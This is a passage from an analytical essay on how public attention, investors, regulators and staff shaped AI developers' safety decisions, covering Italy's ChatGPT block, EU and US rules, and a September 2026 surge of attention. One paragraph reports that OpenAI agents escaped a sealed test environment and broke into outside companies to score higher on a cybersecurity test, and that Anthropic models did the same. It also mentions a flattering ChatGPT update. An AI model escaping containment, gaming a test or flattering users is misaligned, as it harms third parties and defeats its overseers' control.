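In 2025, by contrast, OpenAI overruled its own specialists on the flattering update, and in October it announced plans to allow erotic conversations for adults. Krueger told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". OpenAI had more at stake by then as well as more fame, since dropping one customer costs much less than making the main product less appealing. But the large user base had also changed who worked there, as OpenAI hired thousands of people to run a consumer product, many of them from technology giants that make money by holding users' attention. Turley recalled that measuring how often people used ChatGPT had been controversial when he introduced it in early 2023. Two years later, OpenAI used that measure to help decide which model to launch.

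Google employees also failed to stop the company from signing a classified AI deal with the Pentagon, The Information reported. Staff objections probably have the most influence when many employees are ready to resign and a rival with better practices is ready to hire them.

### Investors and the stock market

Much of the pressure behind OpenAI's interest in daily users came from investors. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that the company had to justify a $500 billion valuation and raise billions more for staff, chips and data centres. Until its models achieved something spectacular, its success depended partly on how many people used ChatGPT and paid for it.

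OpenAI and Anthropic both filed confidentially in early June 2026 to sell shares to the public. A listing could strengthen the scrutiny effect, because a scandal would lower the share price the same day and shareholders could sue over risks the company had hidden. It could just as easily strengthen the competition effect, because the price would also fall when a rival released a better model. Much depends on how many votes the new shareholders get. Hornstein wrote in September that it was unclear how the talk of slowing down would affect the two offerings.

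A developer that holds back its best model looks like a business threat to investors in companies that both buy its models and compete with it. Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz predicted in April 2026 that only the developers themselves would soon have access to the most powerful models. He sits on the board of Cursor, which buys Anthropic's models and competes with its programming tool.

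### Which precautions each group rewards

| Group | Precautions it has supported | Precautions it has resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Withdrawing absurd flattery; refusing to help with surveillance | Cooler replies, mental health guardrails and the loss of a favourite model |
| Business customers | Disclosing risks; giving notice of limits | Hidden limits and a slower pace of new models |
| Staff and recruits | Restrictions on companion chatbots; limits on military use | Few clear cases, though product teams favoured the flattering update |
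| Investors | Few clear cases | Restricted access to the strongest models |

Most of the precautions in the middle column address harms that people can recognise and discuss. The column does not include longer testing for rare, severe dangers, although most Americans say in polls that they want it. Staff are the most likely group to reward such testing, because they know when a company has cut it short. Users rarely find out, and the GPT-4o protests suggest that many would object if testing led a company to remove something they liked.

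## How governments respond to attention

In the Just Capital poll, most Americans wanted AI development to slow down. No user can slow it by switching chatbots, but a government can require every developer to take the same precautions. Public attention could therefore make developers more careful by leading politicians and regulators to act. It could also make them less careful if politicians who read about AI every day decide that their country must win a race to develop it. Governments responded in both ways after ChatGPT appeared, and some moved from one response to the other.

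### News coverage and new laws

ChatGPT's release greatly increased press coverage of AI. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) counted an average of 132 articles a month on a group of news sites in the six months before the release and 842 a month afterwards.

American state legislators also became much busier with AI. *Tracking AI Policy in the U.S. States*, by CAID, a research centre at the University of Denver, counts 64 bills mainly about AI in 2022, 328 in 2023 and 657 in 2025. The centre thinks ChatGPT likely set off the first surge but did not test this. The totals depend on what counts as an AI bill. VCU RISE, an institute at Virginia Commonwealth University, found only 132 in 2023 and 470 in 2024. According to LexisNexis (2023), most of the measures that states were considering in March 2023 would have created task forces, commissions or agencies, and a task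 force does not restrict developers.

*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) examined the link between public and political attention using almost five million public tweets about AI, 1,477 tweets by members of Congress and 5,773 New York Times articles, all from 2017 to 2019. When public tweeting about AI rose by one standard deviation, as in an unusually busy week, members of Congress tweeted about AI 22% more than usual. An equivalent rise in New York Times articles was associated with a 13% increase.

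When the public tweeted more about innovation and the economy, so did Congress, but the link was not statistically significant for ethics or international competition. Over the three years, the share of Congress members' AI tweets that discussed ethics rose from almost none to about half, but this growth did not follow the public's interest. Attention may therefore put AI on politicians' agenda without persuading them to favour caution.

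The study covers tweets rather than laws, and it ends three years before ChatGPT. People who tweet about AI also differ from the general public. Schiff warns that outside events could have influenced both the public and Congress.

The same difficulty affects *The Causal Link between News Framing and Legislation* (2018), which was not about AI. It found that heavy news coverage of a subject helps predict later federal legislation. Despite the word "causal" in the title, this does not prove that the coverage causes the legislation. A dangerous new product could make headlines one year and lead to a law the next, even if no legislator had read the headlines. ChatGPT made news and also showed what the technology could now do, and no study has separated the two influences on lawmakers. The economy matters too. Researchers interviewed by the Niskanen Center's *Making AI Policy* found that between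 2018 and 2022, states were less likely to adopt AI policies when inflation or unemployment rose.

### Italy blocks ChatGPT

In Italy, each step from press coverage to changes at a developer is documented. On March 20, 2023, a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. It could also have exposed names, email addresses and the last four digits of subscribers' payment cards. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an inquiry because of press reports about the bug, according to its final decision in the case, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*, write that "vast media coverage" of ChatGPT had preceded the inquiry.

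On March 30 the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. Besides the bug, it found that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no proper legal basis for training models on that data, and did not check that users were at least 13. ChatGPT also gave false information about real people. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy, and on April 11 the Garante set conditions for its return.

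| What the Garante required | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Explain how training uses personal data | Published an explanation and linked to it where people register |
| Let people object to this use | Added an objection form and a way for users to opt out |
| Correct false information about people, or delete it if correction was impossible | Accepted requests, but was still researching how to make corrections |
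| Stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training | Cited its "legitimate interest" instead |
| Turn away users who declare that they are under 18 | Turned away those under 13, and asked older children to confirm a parent's consent |
| Plan a real age check by the end of September | Chose an outside company to check identity documents or estimate age from a photograph |
| Agree a public information campaign with the Garante | Placed newspaper notices without that agreement, then offered radio and television messages |

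ChatGPT returned on April 28, although OpenAI had not fully met every condition. The changes gave people more control over their data and required fairly little of the company. OpenAI could still train models on personal data, and a child could still enter a false date of birth. None of the conditions concerned dangerous capabilities.

Fame probably influenced the Garante's choice of target, since its objections to training on personal data would have applied to many other language models. But fame was not a requirement, since the Garante had also acted against the much smaller companion app Replika in February 2023.

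Italy's later fine against OpenAI achieved less than its block of ChatGPT. The Garante fined the company €15 million in November 2024. A court in Rome suspended the decision in March 2025, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), and annulled it in March 2026. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* explains that the court held that Italy had no right to judge OpenAI, without clearing the company of wrongdoing. By then OpenAI had been running ChatGPT in Italy for almost three years under the changes it made in 2023. The block, which cut OpenAI off from its users in Italy, had led it to make those changes within four weeks.

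### Promises and summits

Kraus (2025) writes in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* that the world "woke up" to AI in early 2023. Within four months of ChatGPT's release, 58% of American adults had heard of it. By late May, Sam Altman had testified before Congress and was warning of human extinction.

The White House responded by negotiating with the companies. In July 2023 seven of them made the voluntary commitments, which they and later signatories kept unevenly. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the G7 group of wealthy democracies had "built heavily upon" these commitments in its code of conduct for AI developers, which recommends testing for biological threats and for models that could copy themselves. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that went further and required developers to report safety tests of the most powerful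 models. The order covered models based on the computing power used to train them, not their number of users.

In November 2023 Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The United States, China and the European Union were among those that signed a declaration warning of serious, even catastrophic, harm from the most advanced models. Britain had already put £100 million into a group of experts that became its AI Safety Institute, and the United States announced its own institute that month. A government institute can examine dangers that reporters and users cannot see.

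The summits also gave developers deadlines. At the next one, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the following summit in Paris. Meta published its first framework in February 2025, a week before the Paris summit, and xAI released a draft as the summit began. The timing suggests that the promise affected at least when the companies published. DeepSeek, which had made no such promise, still had no framework in June 2026.

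This is one of the few signs that attention, through governments, led developers to address rare, severe dangers as well as everyday faults. But publishing a framework is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model. Governments also had reasons to act besides ChatGPT's fame. GPT-4 had shown how quickly the technology was improving, and well-known scientists were warning about it.

### What ChatGPT changed in the AI Act

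*General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) notes that ChatGPT's popularity surprised the European Union's legislators. They had already begun to reconsider the AI Act by then, though people often say ChatGPT's popularity forced them to rewrite it.

In April 2021, the European Commission proposed regulating AI according to its use. Software for screening job applicants would face strict rules, while a spam filter would not. A general-purpose model, which can do both jobs and thousands of others, did not fit this scheme. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, recalls that the Future of Life Institute and others pointed out the gap in August 2021. Slovenia raised the question that November while it chaired the Council, which represents the member states, and France took it further in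 2022. The European Parliament was debating it by summer 2022, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023).

Before ChatGPT became widely known, the Council of the EU was willing to leave the hard decisions about AI models like the one behind ChatGPT to the European Commission. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, attributes this partly to pressure from large technology companies. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed separate rules for developers of such models, and the final agreement that December kept most of the idea. Uuk concludes that ChatGPT had made a known problem "politically impossible to ignore".

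Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which pushed for these rules, and so has a reason to stress that others saw the gap early. But independent research also suggests that ChatGPT did not transform the debate. CAIS's *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises a study by Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer, who found that the narratives in Parliament's documents stayed much the same from 2020 to 2024. Members already believed they could and should regulate AI, and ChatGPT seems to have made that idea more urgent.

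The rules now require every developer of a general-purpose model to document it, respect copyright law and summarise its training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for serious dangers, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only on August 2, 2026. It can now demand information, order a model off the market and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

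Companies can sign a code of practice to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Meta is at least as well known as most of the signatories, so fame alone was not enough to make it accept public obligations.

### Rules that count users

Regulators usually decide whether to investigate a famous company. But the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms and search engines, imposes extra duties based on the number of users. The threshold is 45 million users a month in the EU, about a tenth of the population.

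On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act. ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). From January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce the risks its service creates for society, including harm to elections, children and mental well-being. It must also undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data.

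The process was slow even though the number of users was never in doubt. *Searching for Answers* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) reports that OpenAI had disclosed 120.4 million users by October 2025. The Commission had hoped to decide by the end of March 2026 (Agence Europe, *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a 'Very Large Online Platform'*, 2026), but lawyers first had to settle whether a chatbot that writes its own answers is a search engine. It is still unclear how far the duties cover conversations in which ChatGPT does not search the web, which may include many of the exchanges that most worry psychiatrists. Vermeulen and Lemoine think OpenAI may have to assess those conversations too, as part of a related system.

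User numbers play a smaller part in the EU AI Act. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Commission can also designate other models after considering the seven criteria in Annex XIII. One is the model's reach in the EU market, which the Commission must presume to be high if at least 10,000 registered businesses there can use the model. Another is the number of registered end-users, for which the annex gives no threshold.

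California's SB 53, a law passed in September 2025, covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

| Rule | What brings a developer under it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | 45 million monthly users in the EU and a Commission decision | Assess and reduce risks to society; audits; access for researchers |
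| AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ training operations, or a Commission decision that considers users among other criteria | Test for serious dangers; report incidents; protect the model |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ training operations and revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents |

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission, explains why a regulator might count a model's users. A chatbot with a slight political bias does little harm if a few thousand people use it, but with millions of users it could gradually shift public opinion, even if the model is not especially capable. The study proposes that developers above a certain size tell the authorities how many monthly users they have.

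Röttger and colleagues also argue that wide use alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe, but a very capable model might. A rule based only on user numbers would have missed Claude Mythos Preview, which only a small group of partners could use. User thresholds place a lasting duty of care on developers with many users, even if there has been no scandal. But these duties are better suited to harms that grow with everyday use than to rare, severe dangers.

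### American inquiries into chatbots

In the United States, consumer chatbots drew the most official scrutiny in 2025 after two stories about children: the leak of Meta's chatbot rules and the lawsuit over Adam Raine's death. On September 11, the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into chatbots that act as companions (listed in the references of *AI Agents Under EU Law*, 2026). The agency ordered Google's parent company, Meta and its subsidiary Instagram, OpenAI, xAI, Snap and Character.AI to explain how they tested these products and protected children. Anthropic, with far fewer consumers, did not receive an order. The agency was seeking information and did not accuse any company of breaking the law.

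Five days later Raine's father and other parents testified in the Senate. Hours before the hearing, OpenAI announced that it would try to estimate users' ages and apply stricter rules to teenagers. It introduced parental controls at the end of the month. The inquiry cannot have prompted those controls, because OpenAI had promised them before the inquiry began, when the company was already facing the lawsuit and the press coverage. The hearing probably influenced when OpenAI announced its plan to estimate ages. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI would have taken that step without the hearing, since the lawsuit also gave it a strong reason.

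### AI as a national prize

The success that alarmed regulators also convinced governments that they needed their own AI companies. In 2022, France proposed extending the AI Act to general-purpose models. About eighteen months later, in late 2023, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for these models, so that European companies could compete in what the three governments called "the global race of AI".

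Kraus connects the change with Mistral, a French start-up that raised €105 million in June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT's release. Cédric O, a co-founder and France's former minister for digital affairs, warned that the law "could kill Mistral". President Macron had supported technology companies for years before ChatGPT, but ChatGPT helped create one that France wanted to protect. The final law kept the rules despite the opposition.

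Other Europeans wanted to know how to repeat OpenAI's success. *Decoding ChatGPT's success* (2024), a brief from the Dutch research institute Clingendael, examines why the chatbot became so well known and calls the risks of giving up on AI "simply too big". On this view, ChatGPT's fame is a reason to catch up.

American politicians had adopted the idea of an AI race with China before most of the public had heard of OpenAI. In Schiff's data, the share of Congress's AI tweets that mentioned international competition rose from almost nothing to about a quarter between 2017 and 2019, and public tweeting had no detectable influence on that share. American searches for "AI race" rose significantly after ChatGPT's release, according to Kraus. In late 2024, a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AI more capable than humans.

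### DeepSeek and the Paris summit

DeepSeek's sudden fame in January 2025 made the race seem much closer. Its R1 model appeared to match leading American models at a fraction of the cost, and shares in Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, suffered record losses. An influential donor to President Trump called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry.

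Trump cancelled Biden's executive order on AI on January 20, his first day in office and a week before Nvidia's shares fell. DeepSeek therefore cannot explain why his administration began this policy, though it gave officials a new argument for it.

DeepSeek's fame also attracted regulators. On January 30 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, much as it had done with OpenAI. OpenAI had offered to cooperate, but DeepSeek replied that European law did not apply to it. Public pressure that acts through regulators works poorly on a company that does not accept their authority.

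The change of mood was clear at the Paris summit in February 2025, which the organisers renamed the AI Action Summit and focused on economic opportunity and large investments. The American vice president, JD Vance, criticised "hand-wringing about safety" and said restrictions would paralyse a promising technology. The United States and Britain refused to sign the closing statement. Soon afterwards, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not study bias. The G7 leaders' statement on AI that June did not contain the word "safety".

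Kraus gives several reasons for this turn besides the race with China. Trump's administration associated "AI safety" with left-wing views on race, gender and misinformation, and it resented European rules that fined American companies. Technology companies lobbied against regulation, and AI was starting to earn substantial revenue. France had begun planning its summit before Trump's election, so his administration cannot have caused the whole change. Public attention contributed to some of these pressures, because ChatGPT's popularity attracted investment and new companies, which then lobbied governments, but it had little to do with others, such as Trump's dislike of foreign regulation.

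American policy continued in the same direction. In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan that promised to remove "red tape", and Trump signed an order to speed up permits for data centres. The Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposal to stop states from enforcing most of their AI laws, but in December Trump ordered officials to challenge such laws in court and to draft a federal law that would override many of them. Although the administration opposed regulation, the order told officials to leave state protections for children in place. Harm to children was one of the harms that had caused the most public anger.

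Anthropic's new safety framework provides some evidence that this political change affected a developer's caution. In February 2026, the company said it was narrowing its promise to pause partly because governments had come to favour competitiveness over safety. That reason could be an excuse, but the effect is plausible, because a developer has more to lose by acting alone if it expects no government to hold its rivals to the same standard.

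### Washington restrains releases

In 2026 the American government pushed AI developers both toward and away from caution. Early in the year the Defense Department stopped using Claude because Anthropic would not drop its limits on military use, punishing the company for its restraint. But on June 2 the administration issued an executive order asking developers to submit new models for testing before release, and later that month OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 under government pressure.

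The June measures slowed the release of American companies' best products, even though the officials behind them wanted those companies to stay ahead. This fits neither the view that attention leads to regulation nor the view that it leads to a race. The officials' reasons could still be consistent, because a model that can break into computer systems is valuable to the country that has it and dangerous if others can use it. A government that regards AI as a strategic asset may therefore want developers to build models quickly but release them carefully. Such a policy could reduce misuse by the public without slowing the race to build more powerful models.

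It is uncertain how much public attention contributed. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, eight weeks before the order, drew enormous publicity. But officials also learned from it what the model could do, and the model's hacking ability would have worried them even without press coverage. Unlike the Digital Services Act, the American measures applied to models because of their capabilities, regardless of how many users they had. A better test of the effect of attention would be whether the government restrained an equally capable model from a little-known developer.

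## The surge of public attention in September 2026

Public attention to AI had been growing for nearly four years when attention to its dangers jumped almost overnight in September 2026. The trigger was a post on X in which Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher little known outside the industry, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. The Associated Press dates the post to September 8. Coxon had worked for three years, at OpenAI and then Anthropic, on pretraining, the first main stage of training a model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.

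Coxon's post did not expose a particular fault. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, not fake. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, reports that Coxon had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but worried about what the race would lead companies to do later. The post therefore gave Anthropic no specific problem to fix, unlike an OSHA press release that names an employer for a missing guardrail.

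### How large the surge was

The post reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to an Associated Press report, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (MPR News, 2026). X counts repeat views by the same person, so the true number was probably lower, but the gap between this warning and earlier ones is far too large for repeat views to explain. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the warning with two earlier resignations over safety, and *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) gives later figures for Coxon and for a colleague who backed him.

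| Post on X | Date | Views |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike resigns from OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma resigns from Anthropic | February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic | September 2026 | 159 million within days |
| Evan Hubinger of Anthropic supports Coxon | September 2026 | 41 million within days |

Part of the surge came from a senior employee still working at Anthropic. Hubinger leads the company's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. He wrote that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

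Counts of searches and news articles before and after the post would measure public attention better than views on X, which mostly reflect what X shows its users. They would also allow a comparison with ChatGPT's release, after which monthly coverage of AI on one group of news sites rose about sixfold. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention in the days after the post and says that AI executives then added to it by calling for a slowdown.

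Polls do not show a comparable jump in concern. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a September poll in which 64% of American adults held that view, 27% thought the pace about right and 8% thought it too slow. An Economist/YouGov poll in May had already found 71% who thought AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). Because different pollsters ran the two polls, the lower September figure does not show that concern fell, but concern was clearly widespread months before Coxon resigned. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that about eight in ten adults in the September poll wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control.

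The surge may have changed how much people thought about the danger more than whether they believed in it. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from around the beginning of June. Of those voters, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Asking the same voters again in October would have shown whether more of them prioritized AI after the surge.

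### Why this warning spread

Others had made Coxon's argument before. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, had left Google in 2023 to speak freely about similar risks. Lichtenberg thinks the audience had changed, partly because of opposition to data centres, which house the computers that run AI. Polls showed a majority coming to oppose them in February and March 2026, around the time Sharma resigned. By September, 77% of respondents in one survey worried that data centres would raise electricity prices. Semafor reported another poll in which nearly four in ten adults thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier.

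*One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (Lambert, 2026) gives more weight to events in AI itself. Researchers had warned of extinction for years without reaching many people, but by September the public had also heard about AI models breaking into companies' systems and solving famous problems in mathematics. Lambert adds that "fear sells" because people find frightening stories hard to ignore.

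Chance may also have played a part. Lichtenberg cites the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who describe how a claim can grow more plausible to people simply because they keep hearing it. Each person who repeats the claim makes the next more likely to repeat it. This can happen with true claims as well as false ones, so Coxon's enormous audience is not evidence that he was more right than Sharma. If chance did help decide which warning spread, the episode is more useful for studying attention, because the surge was not simply a response to a new danger that week.

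### Words, promises and costly acts

On Saturday, September 12, four days after Coxon's post, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them with employee-like access, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek a safety agreement with China. Olson (2026) reports in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which owns xAI, endorsed a potential pause in AI development that same weekend. Global stock markets dipped the following Monday.

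On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. President Trump called it "morally binding", but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

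Two months later, on November 30, Anthropic announced more costly measures. Amodei wrote that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

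On the same day, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). OpenAI suggested defining the limits by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Both companies thought some limit on speed might be useful, but they disagreed on how to measure it.

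| Date in 2026 | Step | Kind | What the company gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 12 | Amodei calls for slower development | Words | Nothing directly |
| September 12–13 | Four companies endorse a potential pause | Words | Nothing unless a pause follows |
| September 29 | Six companies sign the White House accord | Promise | Little, because breaking it carries no stated penalty |
| By November 30 | Anthropic begins working with embedded evaluators | Promise partly carried out | Some secrecy and control over bad news |
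| November 30 | OpenAI proposes limits on capability | Words | Nothing unless developers adopt them |
| November 30 | Anthropic announces its training delay and other restrictions | Costly act | Time, and probably revenue |

OpenAI's decision to postpone its share sale is harder to classify. Altman said in late September that the company would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions". Staying private might protect it from shareholders who want faster growth. But delaying a share sale does not by itself make any model safer, and Basu notes that OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time.

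Anthropic's delay was the clearest case of caution in the table, but it may have done little to postpone dangerous capabilities. The AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), modelled the delay as postponing them by a median of 2 to 3 days, or roughly one day for every two or three weeks of waiting. Anthropic could keep learning from its smaller-scale research, which continued during the delay, and its rivals could keep training their own models.

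The estimate covers only when dangerous capabilities arrive, but a delay can have other benefits. A model that arrives only slightly later could still be safer if Anthropic uses the six weeks to secure its computers against theft or to find a better way of training the model. It will be hard to judge whether the delay helped until Anthropic has trained the model.

### What had already begun before September

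Developers had been moving towards a slowdown for months before Coxon's post went viral, and had reasons unrelated to it, so the post does not explain everything that followed.

On June 4, Anthropic called for a mechanism to coordinate a worldwide pause. It was the first such call from a frontier developer, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic said at the time that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, and warned that AI might soon develop the next generation of AI with little human supervision. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had escaped a sealed test environment, reached the internet, and broken into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test.

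Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training its models. Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models about a week after OpenAI did, and both companies said they were pausing some evaluations while they added monitoring and safeguards. These pauses slowed the companies' work and came more than a month before Coxon resigned. The incidents also attracted plenty of attention, so publicity could have contributed to the pauses. But a company whose software has just broken into other companies has an obvious reason to stop and find out why, even without publicity.

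Late that July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers, and later more than 1,200, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition asking the American government to support an international effort to control the pace of AI development. OpenAI's chief scientist signed it, and so did Amodei, as The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports. Altman said that OpenAI had helped with the wording. The signatories argued that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any company from slowing down alone. Gan's model of racing laboratories leads to much the same conclusion.

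The most telling evidence is that Amodei's essay seems to fulfill a promise Anthropic made before Coxon resigned. On September 2, Fortune (2026) reported on a blog post in which Anthropic described temporary changes to its pace of work, mentioned the July petition, and promised to say more "in the coming weeks" about how it would contribute to coordinated pacing. Coxon resigned on September 8, and Amodei's essay appeared on September 12. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that the temporary changes were a good first step but that the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

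Models were also improving quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, with large gains in science, coding and cybersecurity. Its leaders and the head of Nvidia openly discussed whether artificial general intelligence had arrived, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Over the following weekend OpenAI expressed worry about AI in several blog posts, including one in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that the world was unprepared for AI that improves itself. Given the new model and these worries, OpenAI might have called for a slowdown that month even without the public attention.

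### What attention may have added

Attention could still have affected how many companies joined in and how soon. Employees of several developers had signed the July petition, but in September the companies themselves endorsed a potential pause, only days after the post. Coxon had accused only OpenAI and Anthropic, so SpaceX and Google had less to explain. But silence would have been awkward for any developer that weekend, and joining the others did not commit it to anything.

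Lichtenberg writes that politicians also responded faster than they had to earlier warnings. Within about 48 hours, Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called the risk "scary as hell". By September 10, Josh Hawley, another Republican, had opened an investigation into OpenAI's July break-in at Hugging Face, which had been public knowledge for seven weeks. Hawley may already have been preparing the investigation, but the timing at least suggests that a security incident can draw more official scrutiny once the public is thinking about AI risk.

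Comparing Coxon's resignation with Sharma's gives a rough test of the effect of attention. Both gave grave warnings when they left Anthropic, within seven months of each other, but Coxon's warning reached an audience more than a hundred times as large. Anthropic loosened its promise to pause in the month that Sharma left, and called for a slowdown within days of Coxon's departure. The contrast fits the scrutiny effect, but it is weak evidence because too much else had changed between February and September. By September, Anthropic's models had broken into real systems, and the company had already asked for a way to coordinate a pause.

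The White House accord also has more than one plausible cause. Basu presents it as Washington's response to an alarming series of safety failures, including the break-ins. Those failures gave officials a reason to act, while public alarm made it harder to do nothing. Trump opposed slowing AI down because he feared that China would gain an advantage, so a voluntary accord let him respond to the alarm without holding back American companies. The accord still goes beyond the image-building of the boycotted firms in McDonnell and King's study, because it mentions outside evaluation and leaves open future laws.

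Anthropic's training delay is the hardest step to connect with the surge. Amodei announced it twelve weeks after Coxon's post and said that no incident had prompted it. He wrote instead that AI was surpassing human abilities "in domain after domain" and that developers needed time to steer it safely. However, a chief executive would be unlikely to say that he had delayed a model because of bad publicity.

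Critics were still putting pressure on Anthropic in November. On November 18, the day before the company sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety led a public statement about the risks Anthropic was taking. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, had signed it by November 24. Amodei announced the delay twelve days after the statement, so the publicity may have influenced when or how he announced it. But he had supported slower development since at least July, so it would be a mistake to credit the decision mainly to outside pressure.

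The surge probably led to earlier and wider calls for restraint, and made the accord more likely. There is much less evidence that it caused companies to give up anything substantial, because the pauses that required real sacrifices began before the surge and the later delay has other good explanations. A stronger test would need internal documents from before September 8 showing what each company was already planning.

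### What continued regardless

On the day the companies signed the accord, OpenAI held its annual developer conference and launched several products meant to let AI work more independently, including a personal assistant. During Altman's speech, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems. The story named a company and a specific failure, so it met the conditions for effective publicity better than Coxon's post did, but OpenAI went ahead with the launches.

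Trump spent part of the same day promoting AI. He opened an AI-powered website for government services, promised not to "stifle" the technology, and ordered federal agencies to call it "Super Intelligence" instead of AI.

Developers also kept releasing new models. Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, before it announced its pause on general releases. The same month, ARC Prize, an organisation that tests AI reasoning, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to score 100% on its latest test. Developers would have begun work on these models well before releasing them, so the releases are limited evidence of indifference to the public. A decision like Anthropic's not to begin training a new model is a better sign of what a company changed after September.

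Anthropic's share sale went ahead on November 19 and was the largest ever, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Two months of publicity about human extinction, much of it based on what Anthropic's own staff had said, had not deterred investors.

### Whether danger sells

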